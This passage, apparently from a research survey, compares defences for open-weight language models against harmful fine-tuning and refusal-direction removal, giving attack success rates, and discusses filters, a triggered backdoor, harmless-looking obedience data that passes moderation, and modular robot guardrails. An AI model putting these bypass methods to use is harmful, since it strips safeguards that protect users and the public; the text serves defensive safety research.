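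After fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, a tenth of them harmful, Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 8.3% of requests with Booster and 33.7% with ordinary safety training. The model was about 93% accurate at the customer's task either way. Safety training took about three times as long with Booster, but a company has to do it only once. After 2,500 examples, the rates rose to 50.9% and 75.3%, so Booster mostly delayed the loss of refusals. Booster also needs careful tuning, because too large a λ or α made it useless.

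### A defence that its designers credit to depth

Neither TAR nor Booster includes a term that spreads the safeguard. Representation noising comes closer. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, started from the observation that safety mechanisms occupy a small share of the weights and leave harmful abilities intact behind them. Their method minimises

ℓ_stability + α · ℓ_noise − β · ℓ_ascent.

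The first term is the model's error on harmless text, and the last is its error on harmful answers, which training is meant to raise. The middle term measures how far the internal activity on harmful text is from random noise. Pure noise would contain no information about the text, so later layers could not use it to build a harmful answer. The program applies this term layer by layer throughout the network.

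On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, Llama-2-7B scored 0.05 before fine-tuning and about 0.74 after fine-tuning on 10,000 harmful examples. With representation noising, it scored 0.12 to 0.13. Extra training on refusals gave no protection, with scores of 0.74 to 0.76. Representation noising lowered the MMLU score only from 46% to 45%, and the model could still learn harmless tasks.

To test whether depth explained the result, Rosati and colleagues repeated the training with some layers frozen.

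| Layers frozen during the defence | Harmfulness after 1,000 examples | After 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| 20 to 31 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| 10 to 20 | 0.13 | 0.55 |
| 0 to 10 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Last layer only | 0.08 | 0.67 |

They conclude that an effective defence has to be deep, but the results show more clearly that it has to include the early layers. Freezing the last twelve layers made almost no difference, and a defence confined to the early layers might have produced the same pattern. Oddly, freezing the last layer alone did more harm than freezing layers 20 to 31, which include it. A better way to test whether the defence has to be spread across layers would be to train only the early layers and check whether the protection survives.

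Rosati and colleagues found that more aggressive fine-tuning could defeat their own defence, and so could a different set of harmful questions from the one they had trained against.

### Small changes to the tests

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, repeated the original tests of TAR and representation noising on the models their designers released. The original code for representation noising always presented the attacker's training examples in the same order. When Qi, Wei and colleagues randomised the order, some attacks succeeded, and random variation alone was also enough to defeat TAR. Changing the training software, adjusting the attack slightly or rewording the test prompt could also make a defence look much weaker.

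They compare a sound security claim to the rating of a safe. One standard certifies that a safe withstands an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes, but does not cover other tools or longer attempts. TAR's designers first claimed resistance to up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, while a later version of their paper claims resistance to hundreds.

Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tried attacks that don't involve fine-tuning. They compared several defences on Llama-3.1-8B, including their own, ART, which trains a model to withstand removal of the refusal direction. SEAM is designed to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model's other abilities. The table shows attack success rates.

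| Defence | Fine-tuning, which ignores location | Removing the refusal direction, which uses it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6% | 99.0% |
| Representation noising | 75.8% | 87.0% |
| SEAM | 73.4% | 98.0% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 83.0% |
| ART | 76.8% | 65.0% |
| TAR with ART | 43.0% | 67.0% |

This is close to the test the third claim requires, because it compares an attack that uses the safeguard's location with one that doesn't, on the same model. On the undefended model, using the location raised the success rate by 22 points, but fine-tuning succeeded about three-quarters of the time without using the location. ART made the location much less useful and had no effect on fine-tuning, so an attacker facing ART would do better to ignore the location.

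The two attacks were not equally strong, however. Only a tenth of the fine-tuning examples were harmful, whereas Kuo and colleagues normally tried up to 96 variants of direction removal on each request and counted a success if any of them worked. Their results for TAR vary a lot. In another experiment, with a different classifier used to detect harm, all the variants together raised the success rate against TAR only from 5% to 26%, and the best single variant, chosen in advance, raised it to 6%. The same single-variant test gave a 58% success rate against SEAM.

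Representation noising gave almost no protection against fine-tuning here, and Booster gave only a little, with attacks still succeeding 71.8% of the time. TAR helped most, but it lowered the model's MMLU score from 68.0% to 47.4%. Of these three defences, the two that barely reduced the model's ability also failed to protect it well. TAR may work better because it moves the model further from its original state, as Path-Aware Minimization does with backdoor repairs. None of these experiments measured whether TAR also spreads the safeguard.

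*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) argues that resistance to harmful fine-tuning is an incomplete standard for open-weight models, because people who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or internal activity with far fewer resources. ART's result against fine-tuning shows that resisting removal of the refusal direction is an incomplete standard too. Brugere and colleagues treat harmful fine-tuning as a separate threat with its own defences, but an attacker who has the weights can try both kinds of attack.

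### The same filter on two computers

Many companies put filters around their models. An input filter checks each request before it reaches the model, and an output filter checks the answer before it reaches the user. On a hosted service, both run on the developer's computers. Customers can only send and receive text, all of which passes through the filters. They may know that a filter exists and even how it works, but they can't edit it or switch it off.

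Someone who downloads the model runs it on their own computer and decides which other programs to run with it. The model produces the same answers with or without a filter, so leaving the filter out doesn't reduce their quality. Users could drop Stable Diffusion's watermark in this way. The filter is equally easy to locate in both situations, but the person who controls the computer is different. Casper and colleagues still consider filters very valuable to release alongside open-weight models, presumably because many users don't want to remove them.

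The developer of a hosted model also controls how customers fine-tune it. Qi, Zeng and colleagues found that adding 100 examples of safe behaviour to 100 harmful ones reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's share of harmful answers from 91.8% to 23.0%. The developer can add such examples to every customer's data, but can't make people who have downloaded a model do the same.

Even a filter that nobody can reach may let harmful material through. Qi, Zeng and colleagues checked their 100 harmful examples with OpenAI's moderation tool, which flagged 17% of the requests and 21% of the answers. GPT-4 flagged all of them. But no tool they tried, including GPT-4, flagged a set of ten examples that contained nothing harmful and trained the model to put obedience first. After training on these, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers to 87.3% of harmful requests.

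Checking the finished model instead of the data has a similar weakness. The researchers planted a backdoor in one version, which gave harmful answers to 4.2% of ordinary test requests and to 63.3% when the trigger was present. In both cases, the attacker only had to make the data or the model appear harmless when checked, without finding or changing the check itself.

### Reasons to keep a safeguard in one place

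Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, argue for separate safeguards in robots that rely on large general-purpose models. They want safeguards that developers can verify and update independently of the model, that can be combined with one another, and that cannot be bypassed while the robot is running. In their design, one layer monitors the robot's perception, planning and control for signs of risk, and another can reject a plan or block a physical command.

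The paper also explains why one filter is not enough. A filter that prevents collisions can't recognise when handing someone a knife is dangerous, and a system that understands the situation may be too slow to prevent a collision. The paper acknowledges the opposing view that safety belongs inside the model, where training can improve its behaviour in general, but objects that if such a model fails in an unfamiliar situation, nothing checks its decision before the robot moves. The paper offers an argument and a design but no measurements.

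Much of the argument also applies to chatbots. A developer can run a filter on a fixed list of requests, count what it misses and what it wrongly blocks, and keep a record of its decisions. If someone finds a way past it, the developer can replace the filter the same day. This doesn't change the model's weights, so its other abilities don't need to be tested again.

A safeguard spread through the weights is harder to audit. In the tests by Xie and colleagues, fragile versions looked as safe as the robust one until the models were pruned. Repairing a spread-out safeguard also means more training, which can alter anything else the model does. A safeguard concentrated inside the model keeps some of the advantages of a separate filter. In ShallowDefend, for instance, a simple rule can check whether the model chose COMPLY or REFUSE.

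The argument for spreading safeguards out is that a single check is a single point of failure. If the filter misses one kind of request, that kind gets through every time unless the model also refuses it. Kim and colleagues warn that checks that rely on language models can be manipulated and become less reliable in situations unlike their training data. A hosted service can use both approaches by running a separate filter around a model whose refusals are spread out.

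Kim and colleagues require that nobody can bypass the safeguard. A separate filter can't meet that requirement once the model is downloaded, so most of the case for using one against misuse no longer holds. That leaves safeguards in the weights, and spreading them out can at least make pruning and similar attacks harder. Casper and colleagues describe staged deployment as a partial remedy, in which the developer first offers limited access, watches for unexpected uses and improves the safeguards before releasing the weights.

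Filters and monitoring still work during that first stage, so a model can look safer than it will be after release. To know what a determined user will be able to do with it, its developer would have to test it with the filters off and the refusals removed. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), which provides software for such tests, found no sign in public disclosures that developers of open-weight models were doing them comprehensively.
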